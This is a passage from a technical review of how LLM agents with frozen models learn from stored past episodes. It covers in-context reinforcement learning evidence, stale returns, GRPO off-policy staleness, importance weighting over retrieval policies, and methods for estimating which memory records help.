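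Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, construct a single attention layer that carries out one update of SARSA or actor-critic, two classical algorithms that improve a policy using estimated values. They also prove that training the layer to copy such updates converges to the right weights if the initial weights are close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. Their prompt contains the algorithm's current parameters as numbers and a trajectory from the current policy, whereas a retrieval agent's prompt contains text from older policies.

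None of these proofs covers a general language model. Some show that suitable weights exist, and others show that a specific kind of training finds them, but a model trained differently may use the same context differently. Lee and colleagues leave open the implications for existing foundation models.

An engineer could match the theory more closely by training the model to use its memory before freezing it. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models to predict expert actions with retrieved episodes in the prompt. Their setup resembles the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. The agents improved substantially on unfamiliar kinds of task and sometimes benefited even from their own failed attempts.

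### General models given their own attempts

The most favourable evidence for general models comes from Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*. They put all of a model's earlier attempts at a task into its prompt with numerical rewards, then asked for another attempt. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 scored each step of its solution. The model found a correct solution to 90% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when the 50 attempts were independent.

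Performance fell when the experimenters set all the rewards to zero. It was also much worse when they removed the rewards and just asked for something different each time, although this also removed the instruction to build on the best attempts. In perhaps the most persuasive test, a model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Each attempt was scored for overlap with the real abstract, and the model could have learned which guesses were closer only from these scores. Its scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while those from independent sampling soon levelled off.

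Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They let the model Qwen-3.5-9B accumulate attempts at programming problems and at ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. The prompt contained true rewards, reversed rewards, random rewards or none. In all four conditions, the model did clearly better than without a memory, and the learning curves were almost the same. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones.

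A second experiment held the attempts fixed and changed only the rewards, using six models and 360 pairs of model and problem. Attempts with true rewards improved on having no memory in 147 pairs, but true rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14. This probably understates the influence of the rewards, because ties counted against true rewards and are likely on problems that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. By this measure, the more capable model benefited more from the attempts but no more from the rewards. GPT-5-mini improved on 39 of its 60 problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 10, but true rewards did best on only two problems for each model.

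Kwon and colleagues also measured copying directly by checking how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced a program from its memory of ten attempts. Researchers who study agent memory call this tendency experience-following.

| What the prompt contains | Worst attempt reproduced | Best attempt reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
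| Ten attempts, this attempt's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

With true rewards in the prompt, the model produced the worst attempt 1.8 percentage points more often and the best 1.9 points more often. An improvement step would have made the worst attempt less common. Still, the model was less likely to copy the worst attempt, and more likely to copy the best, than when it saw the same attempts without rewards.

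Kwon and colleagues estimate that a reward has about 14% as much influence as showing the attempt, measured by the log-probability of the worst attempt. That estimate compares a falsely high reward with no reward. Comparing a falsely high reward with the true low one gives about 27%. For the best attempt, adding the true reward raised the rate of copying more than showing the attempt had. I would call the effect of rewards weak and uneven rather than negligible.

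If each episode improved the policy, the memory at the end of a long run should be more useful than a memory of attempts made without access to any memory. On the programming problems, the two memories led to almost the same average score, 0.245 and 0.250. In ScienceWorld, the memory from the long run did worse.

Both groups' findings may be right for the models and prompts they tested. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini with the earlier attempts in its context. Kwon and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model, showed it at most ten past attempts, and limited each reply to 32 tokens, which leaves no room to reason about the rewards. The groups also measured performance differently. In their tests without rewards, Song and colleagues report the best result so far, which favours variety, whereas Kwon and colleagues report the average result of each attempt.

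Kwon and colleagues didn't test models with more than 100 billion parameters, and all the models in both studies are well behind the strongest of late 2026. Newer models may make better use of scores. To test a particular agent, an engineer can reverse the scores in a copy of its memory and run it again. If the success rate stays the same, the agent isn't learning from the scores.

### Trying something new

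An agent that only repeats its best attempt so far may never find a better one. Song and colleagues note that language models in earlier bandit studies, mostly from 2024, often needed outside help to explore and still did worse than standard algorithms. Their own method also helps the model explore, by alternately prompting it for a new kind of answer and for the best one.

Such instructions don't always work. When Kwon and colleagues told Qwen-3.5-9B not to imitate repeated failures and to try a meaningfully different direction, about 30% of its programs still matched one in memory, the same as without the instruction. Labelling every attempt a failure reduced this only to about 27%. Replacing the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong reduced it to about 12%, below the 16% with no memory. This suggests that an agent trying to avoid repeating failures should store them as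 lessons rather than as full transcripts.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in text-based adventure games with Gemini-2.5-flash. After 50 episodes of *Zork 1*, an agent with transcripts in its prompt scored 25 points, compared with 10 for an agent without learning and 69 for JitRL. Li and colleagues attribute the transcript agent's early plateau to over-reliance on familiar patterns. JitRL has an explicit exploration rule that, with a set probability, gives an untried action a value slightly above the average for the state. This bonus is larger when few similar records exist. However, JitRL can only choose among actions that the model proposes.

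### The same evidence as text or as a correction

Li and colleagues also compared two versions of JitRL on two WebArena sites. Both used the same retrieved evidence, but one added it to the prompt as text and the other used it to correct the model's logits.

| Site | No learning | Evidence in the prompt | Evidence in the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admin | 39.46% | 48.35% | 52.31% |
| Reddit | 39.60% | 54.57% | 57.64% |

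The logit correction did better than the prompt by 4.0 and 3.1 percentage points. If all the figures are averages over the same five attempts, as those for the logit correction are, the prompt achieved about 69% of the logit correction's gain on Admin and 83% on Reddit. So most of the benefit came from having the evidence, regardless of how it was used. Li and colleagues give no error bars, and two sites are too few to show that the remaining difference would hold elsewhere. Part of it may also come from JitRL's exploration bonus, which a list of retrieved episodes lacks.

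The correction has the advantage of being predictable. In one case, the agent had to find customer reviews, and the model gave the Catalog menu a logit of 0.90 and the correct menu, Marketing, 0.70. The correction used past returns to change these to 0.40 and 1.40. If these were the only options, the probability of choosing Marketing would rise from 45% to 73%. A designer can calculate this effect and raise $\beta$ to strengthen it. No comparable setting controls how strongly a model responds to a score in its prompt.

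### Which designs can inherit a theorem?

Of the three designs, only the logit correction has a defined improvement step on the agent's actions. If $\hat A$ equals the frozen model's true advantages, multiplying the model's probabilities by $\exp(\beta \hat A)$ satisfies the improvement condition, so the corrected agent is at least as good as the model alone.

JitRL departs from this in one respect. Its $\hat A$ describes a different policy from the one it reweights, because it always starts from the frozen model's probabilities, while most of its records come from later, corrected policies. The guarantee would hold for a single correction based on records that the agent collected without memory. Extending it to repeated corrections would require an argument like the one Wang gives for a fixed memory, in which the values include the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

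A design that learns which records to retrieve also has a defined step, but on the choice of records. The frozen model is then part of the environment, as in Memento 2, so the theorem doesn't depend on whether the model imitates, improves or ignores what it reads, as long as its response to the same prompt doesn't change. The practical difficulty is that the order of the records matters. Kwon and colleagues found that moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate of copying it from 3.0% to 13.2%. The choice is therefore among ordered lists. Five candidates and three places give 60 such lists, but MemRL keeps only five utilities, one per candidate.

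Retrieving episodes by similarity and giving the model their scores as text involves no defined improvement step at either level. A theorem could apply only if someone measured how the model responds to the retrieved episodes and showed that its response meets the improvement condition. That result would hold only for the model, prompt format and kind of records tested.

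## How can old records mislead an agent whose model is frozen?

An accurate record of an old attempt can still lead the agent to a poor choice because something has changed since the agent wrote it. Four things could have changed, and off-policy theory properly handles only one of them.

| What has changed | Example in the shop | Does off-policy theory cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The composite policy | The agent has learned to sort orders by date | Yes, this is its subject |
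| The environment | A redesign moves the order list to another page | No, it assumes fixed transition probabilities and rewards |
| The tasks | Staff now ask mostly about refunds | In part: action values in old states stay correct, but average success and coverage change |
| The model | An engineer switches to a newer model | It depends on where the theory puts the model |

JitRL corrects action probabilities, so the frozen model is part of its policy. If the model is replaced, the old records simply come from another behaviour policy, although the change is sudden and may be large. MemRL and Memento 2 learn what to retrieve, so the model is part of the environment. A record's utility then measures how well the old model performed with that record in its prompt. Replacing the model changes the environment, as redesigning a website would, and the theory doesn't cover such changes. JitRL has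 a similar problem when its evaluator is replaced, because that changes the rewards.

An engineer can store the date, site version and model version with each record to guard against the changes that the theory assumes don't happen. Changes in the composite policy need a different remedy.

### What a stored return measures

Suppose the shop agent can open a customer's profile page (action $a$) or run a sales report (action $b$). The profile page shows an unsorted list of orders. The old policy read the total in the top row and was right 30% of the time. The current policy sorts the list by date first and is right 80% of the time. The sales report leads to success 50% of the time under both policies.

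The memory holds ten old records of action $a$ and two new ones. On average, their scores give an estimate of

$$\hat Q(a) = \frac{10 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.8}{12} \approx 0.38.$$

The agent therefore prefers the sales report, worth 0.5, to the profile page, now worth 0.8. The ten old scores are correct, but they measure opening the profile page and then reading the top row.

Policy drift in this example is 1, the maximum on Li and colleagues' measure, because on the profile page the agent used to read the top row every time and now never does. The drift would be 1 even if the agent's behaviour everywhere else were identical.

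The average of twelve scores is also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so luck alone could produce an error of this size. But more records of the same age would reduce only the noise. For example, with a thousand old records and two new ones, the agent would have a very precise estimate of about 0.30.

Lifting the average above 0.5 would take seven new records. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate will never collect them, because it has stopped opening profile pages. JitRL's softer correction leaves some probability on action $a$, so the agent can eventually collect these records.

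If the agent is improving, old returns tend to undervalue actions that pay off only with skilful follow-up, while the value of an action that ends the task at once stays the same. An agent that averages old returns may therefore stick with simple routes that it mastered early.

Giving recent scores more weight helps. If the agent used MemRL's update rule for action $a$, starting from zero, the expected value would rise from about 0.29 after the ten old attempts to about 0.55 after the two new ones. This would rank the actions correctly on average, although the constant step size adds noise.

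### Replacing the old ending with a current estimate

*Bootstrapping* is a more direct repair. The agent stores the immediate reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and replaces the rest of the old return with its present estimate of what follows:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\hat Q(s',a').$$

In the shop, $r = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $s'$ is the profile page. The current policy always sorts the list, and attempts that sorted it succeeded 80% of the time on average, so the expected estimate for action $a$ becomes 0.8. All twelve records are useful again as evidence that opening the profile leads to the profile page, which remains true until someone changes the website.

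JitRL's state value for the profile page, an average over all actions, is again 0.38, so bootstrapping from it wouldn't fix the problem. The agent has to estimate each action's value separately and weight it by its *present* probability of choosing that action. This may require another call to the model for each stored next state, and JitRL's memory doesn't currently keep the next state with each entry.

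The repair also makes the estimate noisier. The estimated value of action $a$ now depends on two attempts at sorting, and its standard deviation rises from 0.13 to about 0.28.

Instability is a more serious problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. The slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* describe a "deadly triad" of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (computing many values from shared parameters). Any two are safe together, but with all three the parameters can grow without limit.

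Suppose two consecutive states have estimated values $w$ and $2w$, where $w$ is a shared parameter. All rewards are zero, so the correct $w$ is zero. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a step size of 0.1, updating the first state changes $w$ to $w + 0.1(1.9w - w) = 1.09w$. This moves the first state's estimate towards its target, but moves the target even further in the same direction. On-policy data would include the second state just as often, and each update there would shrink $w$ by 40%. Off-policy data may contain too few of those updates to stop $w$ from moving away from zero.

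This kind of failure can happen without a neural network, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes about Baird's counterexample, a well-known small problem in which linear estimates diverge. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes the usual behaviour of deep networks as a milder "soft divergence", in which errors grow but stay bounded.

A table of records can avoid the triad if it estimates values by averaging. Suppose each record has its own value, and the agent estimates a next state's value as a weighted average of stored values, with fixed, non-negative weights that sum to 1. If two versions of the table differ by at most $D$ in any entry, their averages also differ by at most $D$, so after one round of updates the two versions differ by at most $\gamma D$. When $\gamma < 1$, repeated updates of every record therefore converge to a single set of values, whichever policy produced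 the data.

That answer can still be inaccurate. If averaging over neighbours introduces an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in each round, the final error can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.95$. The proof also requires a fixed memory and a fixed target policy. Adding a record changes the weights and therefore the answer, although averaging still keeps every value within the range the rewards allow.

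MemRL, JitRL and the trained version of Memento avoid the triad by not bootstrapping. This makes them more stable but leaves them with stale returns. One possible compromise is to keep the rewards from the next few steps and bootstrap after that. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* cites experiments in which these multi-step returns improved deep reinforcement learning without correction for differences between policies, even though theory doesn't justify using them this way.

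### How stale can training data be?

The best recent measurements of tolerance to stale data come from training, where the model's weights do change. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. GRPO then makes the rollouts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Generating rollouts is slow, so engineers often train on ones from an earlier version of the model.

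To limit the resulting errors, GRPO divides the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) under the current model by its probability under the old model that produced it. It clips this ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. If an update has pushed the ratio out of this range, the token stops contributing to further movement in that direction.

*Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) trained models on rollouts at least 256 updates old. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) generated data in large batches, so rollouts were up to 1,024 updates old when the model used them. Both measured average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

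| Model and maximum age | Nearly fresh data, GRPO | Stale data, GRPO | Stale data, modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base-4B, about 256 | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, about 256 | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 1,024 | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B, about 1,024 | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

Stale rollouts hurt standard GRPO, but most of the damage was avoidable. Both groups reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks, which inflates the results and can hide a later collapse. Refreshing the data too rarely still reduces accuracy. When Tian and colleagues used a single batch for all 4,096 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 45.7%.

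Zheng and colleagues found that clipping stale data mostly removed tokens the model was uncertain about, which tend to be the most informative. Without clipping, the model at first learned almost as well as it did from fresh data, but then training collapsed. Their modified method removes only the tokens with the most extreme ratios.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse in their runs to failed attempts. Once the current model had made an early token very unlikely, the rest of the attempt described a situation the model would rarely reach, but GRPO kept training the model on it. Ignoring what came after the unlikely tokens prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the unlikely tokens did not. The shop agent's old returns have a similar flaw because they include an ending that the current policy would no longer produce.

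How stale data is depends on how far the policy has moved since producing it, which the number of updates measures only roughly. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates rollouts. In their main tests on two small Llama models, every run was stable when the product of the two was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and every run collapsed when it was at least $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. Doubling the refresh interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable.

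### Why plain retrieval has no ratio to clip

Ratio clipping needs the old policy's probability for each choice. In one set of runs in *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026), the training code instead took the ratio against probabilities that the current model had just recomputed, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping never acted. The clipping rate in the standard logs was exactly zero, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of stability. With a refresh every 96 updates, accuracy on school mathematics problems ended between 10% and 28%. A correction based on the probabilities recorded during generation kept it between 76% and 79%.

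A plain retrieval agent stores text and a score but not these probabilities. Even if it stored them, it would have no numerical update to clip. In GRPO, the ratio scales a token's effect on the weights, and clipping can reduce that effect to zero. In retrieval, a record is either in the prompt or not, and the frozen model determines how strongly an included record affects the next action. A designer could leave out records with extreme ratios, but that would not limit the effect of the rest.

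Training systems also limit the age of their data. According to *DORA* (2026), convergence guarantees in asynchronous optimisation normally require a cap on how many versions old a rollout may be. A retrieval agent has no such cap, and no learning rate to turn down. It can use its first record after 10,000 tasks, and the number of tasks since then is a poor measure of policy drift, because many of the newer records may never affect the current task.

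A simple age limit would introduce its own bias. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that rejecting the oldest rollouts may remove harder problems, because long attempts are more likely to become stale before they finish. In a retrieval memory, an age limit would probably hurt rare tasks most, because an old record may be the only one available.

### Giving old scores less weight

A gentler option is to let old scores fade. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested this with an agent that has four ways to use its past attempts. It can put them straight into the prompt, or turn them into temporary advice in one of three styles. To choose, it looks up how well each option worked on similar tasks, giving each past result a weight of

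$$w_i = \text{similarity}_i \times \lambda^{\text{age}_i},$$

where $\lambda$ is the decay factor and age runs from the newest result retrieved. With $\lambda = 0.998$, a result loses half its weight after about 350 time steps. With 0.990 it takes about 70, and with 0.980 about 35.

| Decay factor | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no decay) | 88.7% | 48.7% |
| 0.998 | 96.0% | 54.0% |
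| 0.990 | 87.3% | 44.7% |
| 0.980 | 90.0% | 48.7% |

Averaged over three runs with one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, slow decay beat no decay by 7.3 percentage points in the text-based household and 5.3 in a simulated online shop. However, the fastest decay did better than the intermediate one in both environments, which is hard to explain by a trade-off between stale and scarce evidence alone. Some of the differences are probably noise, and the best of four settings will tend to look better than it is.

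The decay applied only to feedback about *how to use* the memory, not to which past attempts the agent retrieved, so the experiment doesn't show that agents should prefer recent episodes. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou give a reason for treating the two differently: as the memory grows, an old result may no longer reflect how well an option works, while the attempt itself may still be a good example. By the same reasoning, the agent could still use the ten old profile-page records to find the order list while giving their scores less weight in its estimate of action $a$.

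## Can importance weighting correct for what is stored and retrieved?

Fading a score by its age relies on a guess about how quickly old evidence loses its value. *Importance weighting*, the method behind Jiang and Xie's $C^H$ bound, replaces the guess with a calculation. For $n$ episodes with returns $G_i$ and weights $w_i$, the estimated value of the target policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)},$$

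where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy.

This estimate is right on average. The probability of an episode $\tau$ is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which don't. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so $w = P_\pi(\tau)/P_b(\tau)$ and

$$\mathbb{E}_b[wG] = \sum_\tau P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = J(\pi).$$

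Suppose the shop agent used the search box in 25% of its old episodes, and 80% of those succeeded. To estimate its success rate if it always used the search box, we give search-box episodes a weight of 4 and menu episodes a weight of 0. The expected estimate is $0.25 \times 4 \times 0.8 = 0.8$.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method needs no model of the environment, because it uses only rewards and *propensities*, the probabilities with which the behaviour policy made its choices. But Jiang and Xie's conditions still apply. The analyst must know the propensities, and none may be zero for a choice the target policy makes. The profile-page example violates the second condition, because the old policy never sorted the orders and the present policy always does. All ten old episodes therefore get a weight of zero. If the agent divides by the total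 weight instead of the number of episodes, the expected estimate is the correct 0.8, but only two attempts contribute to it.

### Long episodes

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always takes the same one. An old episode counts only if it matches the target policy at all 20 steps, which happens on average once in $2^{20}$, or about a million, episodes. A matching episode gets a weight of about a million, and all the others get zero. Even after $2^{20}$ episodes, there is a 37% chance that none match and the estimate is zero. The estimator is still unbiased, because rare, very large estimates balance the many zeros.

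Statisticians have several ways of reducing this variance, each with a drawback.

| Form | Change to the estimate | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision | Multiply each reward only by the ratios up to its own step | Usually less variance, and still unbiased | No help if the only reward comes at the end |
| Self-normalised | Divide by the total weight instead of $n$ | The estimate stays within the range of observed returns | A bias that shrinks with more data |
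| Clipped | Cap the largest weights | A few episodes can't dominate | A lasting bias, downwards if rewards are never negative |
| Doubly robust | Start from a model's predicted returns and use weights only to correct its errors | Consistent if either the predictions or the propensities are right | Unreliable if both are wrong |

None of these methods can supply a matching episode where none exists. They work best on short decisions with few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a coach's choice of tool and style one turn at a time. The coach hadn't logged its propensities, so the evaluators estimated them with classifiers. They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights. They don't claim that their estimates are unbiased for whole conversations.

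The problem is worse for a web agent because its actions are pieces of text, so the ratio for one action is itself a product over tokens. An engineer can compute a stored text's probability by feeding it back through the model, though *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that how reliable this is depends on the provider's interface. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids ratios by training a model of the environment and simulating the target policy in it, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurate that model is.

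### What cancels when the model is frozen

A retrieval agent with a frozen model has an advantage here. Suppose it draws a record $m$ at the start of an episode with probability $\mu_{\text{old}}(m|s_1)$ and keeps it in the prompt throughout. The probability of the record and the episode together is

$$d(s_1)\;\mu_{\text{old}}(m|s_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{H} p(a_t|s_t,m)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

where $d$ is the distribution of starting states, $p$ the frozen model and $P$ the environment. Under a new retrieval policy, only $\mu_{\text{old}}$ changes. Everything else cancels in the ratio, and the weight is

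$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{new}}(m|s_1)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(m|s_1)}.$$

Choosing a record is in effect a one-step problem, since the rest of the episode counts as part of the environment. The factor $C^H$ in Jiang and Xie's error bound therefore becomes $C$, which doesn't grow with the number of steps $H$. Here $C$ is now the largest ratio between the two retrieval probabilities. With $C = 2$ and 20 steps, the factor falls from about a million to 2.

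In the shop example with two records, the agent succeeds in 76% of attempts with the first record in its prompt and 60% with the second. The old policy retrieves them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a new one would use 0.9 and 0.1, so the weights are 1.5 and 0.25. The expected estimate is $0.6 \times 1.5 \times 0.76 + 0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.744$, which equals the new policy's success rate. The calculation doesn't require the probabilities of the agent's clicks.

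The cancellation also allows episodes to come from different retrieval policies, including outdated ones, as long as the agent logged the probability it used at the time. The estimate stays unbiased for any new policy chosen without looking at these episodes, provided the model, its sampling settings and the environment don't change.

Designs that retrieve again during an episode have one ratio per retrieval in their weight, so some of the exponential growth returns. JitRL gains much less because it corrects the action probabilities at every step, so its weight is still a product over steps.

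The log must also include the order of the records, which affects more than the copying that Kwon and colleagues measured. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested memories of web pages on factual questions. Changing only the position of the added memory altered the answer in 8 of 12 pilot cases and, in the larger test, altered 10% of their labels for whether a memory helped, hurt or made no difference. In the weight, $m$ therefore stands for the exact ordered list and $\mu$ for its probability.

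### Where the weights fail

With top-$k$ retrieval, the logged list has a propensity of 1 and every other list has a propensity of 0. If a new retrieval policy would choose a different list, the old episodes contain no evidence about that list, however many episodes there are.

Drawing records at random in proportion to their estimated value makes every propensity positive, but some may be tiny. *UpliftMem* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a retriever that builds a set one record at a time. The paper proves that a set's probability falls exponentially with its total shortfall, the sum of how far each choice lies below the best one available. If a set can arise in only one order and its total shortfall is five times the sampling temperature, the retriever returns it less than 0.7% of the time. An undervalued set therefore gets little of the feedback that would correct its estimate.

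New records cause the same problem even with random retrieval. A record written today could not have appeared in yesterday's prompts, so yesterday's episodes can't show its effect. If the new policy gives a total probability of $\varepsilon$ to choices that the old one could never make, the expected estimate is too low by at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, where returns run from 0 to $V_{\max}$. With scores of 0 or 1 and new records in 5% of prompts, the error is at most 5 percentage points. A designer could use this bound to decide how quickly to introduce new records.

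Some agents never store certain episodes. Agent Workflow Memory, for example, writes a routine only after an attempt the model classifies as successful. If the shop agent kept only its successes, every stored score would be 1, so a self-normalised estimate would be 1 for any policy. The engineer can fix this by logging the score and propensity of every attempt, even when the agent discards the text. If failures score 0, counting them is enough, because they add nothing to the weighted sum.

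Rewritten records may have no propensity to put in the denominator of an importance weight. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, have a model turn failed episodes into imagined successes. In one case, an agent exploring a grid of rooms failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way, and the model wrote a record describing how to reach the star. The model can change the steps as well as the goal, so the agent may never have carried out the stored sequence under any policy.

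The records can still be useful. When Hu and colleagues gave 40 of them to the agent as instructions, it reached the goal 34 times. Only two of the failures came from impossible steps. The method raised the average reward in the grid world by 80% compared with an agent that didn't use it.

An off-policy estimator cannot use a rewritten or summarised episode as evidence about past behaviour. The new text can still be an option for the prompt, and the cancellation applies to it, as to any other option, once the agent has logged some attempts made with it. Each rewrite creates a new option, so its count of attempts starts from zero.

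Old logs also may not show which memory design is best. *AMemGym* (2026) compared assistants in live conversations with the same assistants building their memories from another model's conversations. The two tests showed different trends for settings such as the number of memories retrieved, probably because an assistant's memory affects what it says next and therefore what it has to remember.

### Records that never get a chance

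Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, show why an agent may not notice that it lacks evidence about a record. A stored record can affect the answer only if the agent retrieves it. For a given query $q$, the benefit of storing record $m$ is therefore

$$U(m|q) = P(m \text{ retrieved}\,|\,q)\; U_R(m|q),$$

where $U_R$ is the change in the expected score when $m$ is in the prompt. If the first factor is zero, the agent builds the same prompt whether or not the record is in memory. The measured benefit is then zero, even if the record would have supplied the answer. Behnam and Wang's theorem is that no experiment can identify $U_R$ in this case if it holds the other records fixed and randomises only whether $m$ is stored.

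The estimator returns a number near zero for this record without reporting an error, just as it would for a useless record, so an agent that deletes records with low estimates may delete it. Randomly removing other records could bring it into the prompt, but the chance is small. For a record ranked 23rd, with six places in the prompt and a 10% chance of removing each record, the chance is below one in a hundred million.

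This was common in the tests. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversation histories, the retriever never found 61 of the 113 records needed for the answers. On LoCoMo, a similar benchmark, it missed 67%. Better ranking helped only partly. In Mem0, a memory system already in use, the search would have had to return 138 of about 291 records to find half of the missing ones.

Their remedy is to reserve places in the prompt for random records. In the main experiment, four of the six places went to the best-ranked records and two to records from a pool of about 32. Over 90 draws per question, a balanced schedule gave each pool record five or six exposures. With independent random draws, about a third of the pool would have had fewer than five. The estimated effect of a record is then

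$$\hat U_R(m) = \text{average score with } m \;-\; \text{average score without } m,$$

because every draw has the same known propensity and the weights reduce to plain averages. Behnam and Wang state that this is unbiased for every record in the pool. One of their own examples is an exception. The ordinary ranking put a record third, so it was in the prompt on all 90 draws and there was nothing to compare with. A record needs some chance of being left out as well as some chance of being included.

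Random exposure raised the probability that a needed record scored above an unneeded one from 0.54, little better than chance, to 0.66. Among records the retriever nearly always found, the old and new methods performed equally well, at about 0.66. Both methods used the same estimator, so the improvement came from testing neglected records.

On LoCoMo, estimates of a record's contribution transferred poorly to new questions. Estimates made separately for each question separated needed from unneeded records with probability 0.78, but averaging over questions reduced this to 0.58. Most needed records mattered for only one of about thirty questions. On held-out questions, no combination of the earlier estimates correlated above 0.10 with a record's actual contribution. A single number per record, like MemRL's utility, may therefore be an accurate average but a poor guide to the next task. However,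 these questions were about conversations, and a record of how to search an order list may be useful more often than a fact about someone's holiday.

### Counting successes and failures

*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes counting how often the agent succeeds and fails with each record in its prompt, which takes much less computation. A record's success rate converges to $\Pr(\text{success} \mid m \text{ retrieved})$ if that probability stays constant and the record's chance of retrieval never falls below some positive minimum.

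Simsek also assumes that, given the history, retrieval is independent of the outcome. Taken literally, this would mean no record affects success, so every record would have the same score. The proof doesn't need this assumption. Reading the score as a record's *effect* requires retrieval to be independent of the task's difficulty and of the other records in the prompt. Simsek states clearly that the score measures association, not causation.

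In the simulations, the way records were retrieved strongly affected how well their scores tracked usefulness. Each simulation ran 10,000 episodes with 100 records of known usefulness, eight to a prompt. When retrieval was uniformly random, the rank correlation between score and usefulness reached 0.89. In another simulation, the agent retrieved its most useful specialist records only for hard tasks. The difficulty of those tasks gave these records low success rates, and the correlation fell to −0.33. An agent that deleted low-scoring records would have removed its best ones. Looking only at hard tasks raised the correlation to just 0.14.

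Records that are retrieved together are also hard to score separately. Simsek paired a very useful record with a nearly useless one. When the agent always retrieved both, each ended with a score of 0.49. The scores separated clearly only when the useful record appeared alone in about 30% of episodes.

The correlation stayed at about 0.90 when the scores guided retrieval, even without a minimum chance of retrieval. But each record contributed only an eighth of the success probability in this simulation, so the long-run scores ranged only from about 0.44 to 0.56. Once the counts had settled, the retrieval rule was at most about 1.5 times as likely to retrieve the best record as the worst. The result may not hold for top-$k$ retrieval, which gives records outside the top $k$ no chance of being retrieved.

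### Running the same task twice

If an agent can repeat a task, it can measure a record's effect without propensities by attempting the task with and without the record and comparing the scores. The task's difficulty affects both attempts equally, so it cancels when the scores are subtracted.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemCredit*, starting from identical points within tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. Their records were pieces of the agent's interaction history, such as a failed action. In 1,041 comparisons over 45 tasks, 86.9% showed no change. The average effect was 0.054, rising to 0.176 just after a failure. Relevance, the usual basis for retrieval, was almost uncorrelated with the effect (−0.011).

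Guo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict these effects. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the measured effects, but they were evidently a better basis for choosing records than relevance was. Using them raised success on new tasks to 86.6%, compared with 65.7% for keyword search with the same limit on prompt length.

Liang and colleagues compare whole sets of records with an empty memory, which captures cases where two records help only together or contradict each other. On a benchmark of when and how to use stored information, scoring sets instead of separate records raised accuracy by 9.0 and 8.8 percentage points for two model sizes. They also do extra runs on sets that ordinary retrieval would neglect, choosing those most likely to change a retrieval decision. This beat choosing the same number of runs at random by 10.6 and 13.9 points.

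*Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026) applies the same idea to memory rewriting by testing the old and new versions on the same later inputs. All these methods need a task that the agent can safely repeat from the same starting point. That is easy in a simulator, but in a real shop the second attempt might issue a second refund.

### What random exposure costs

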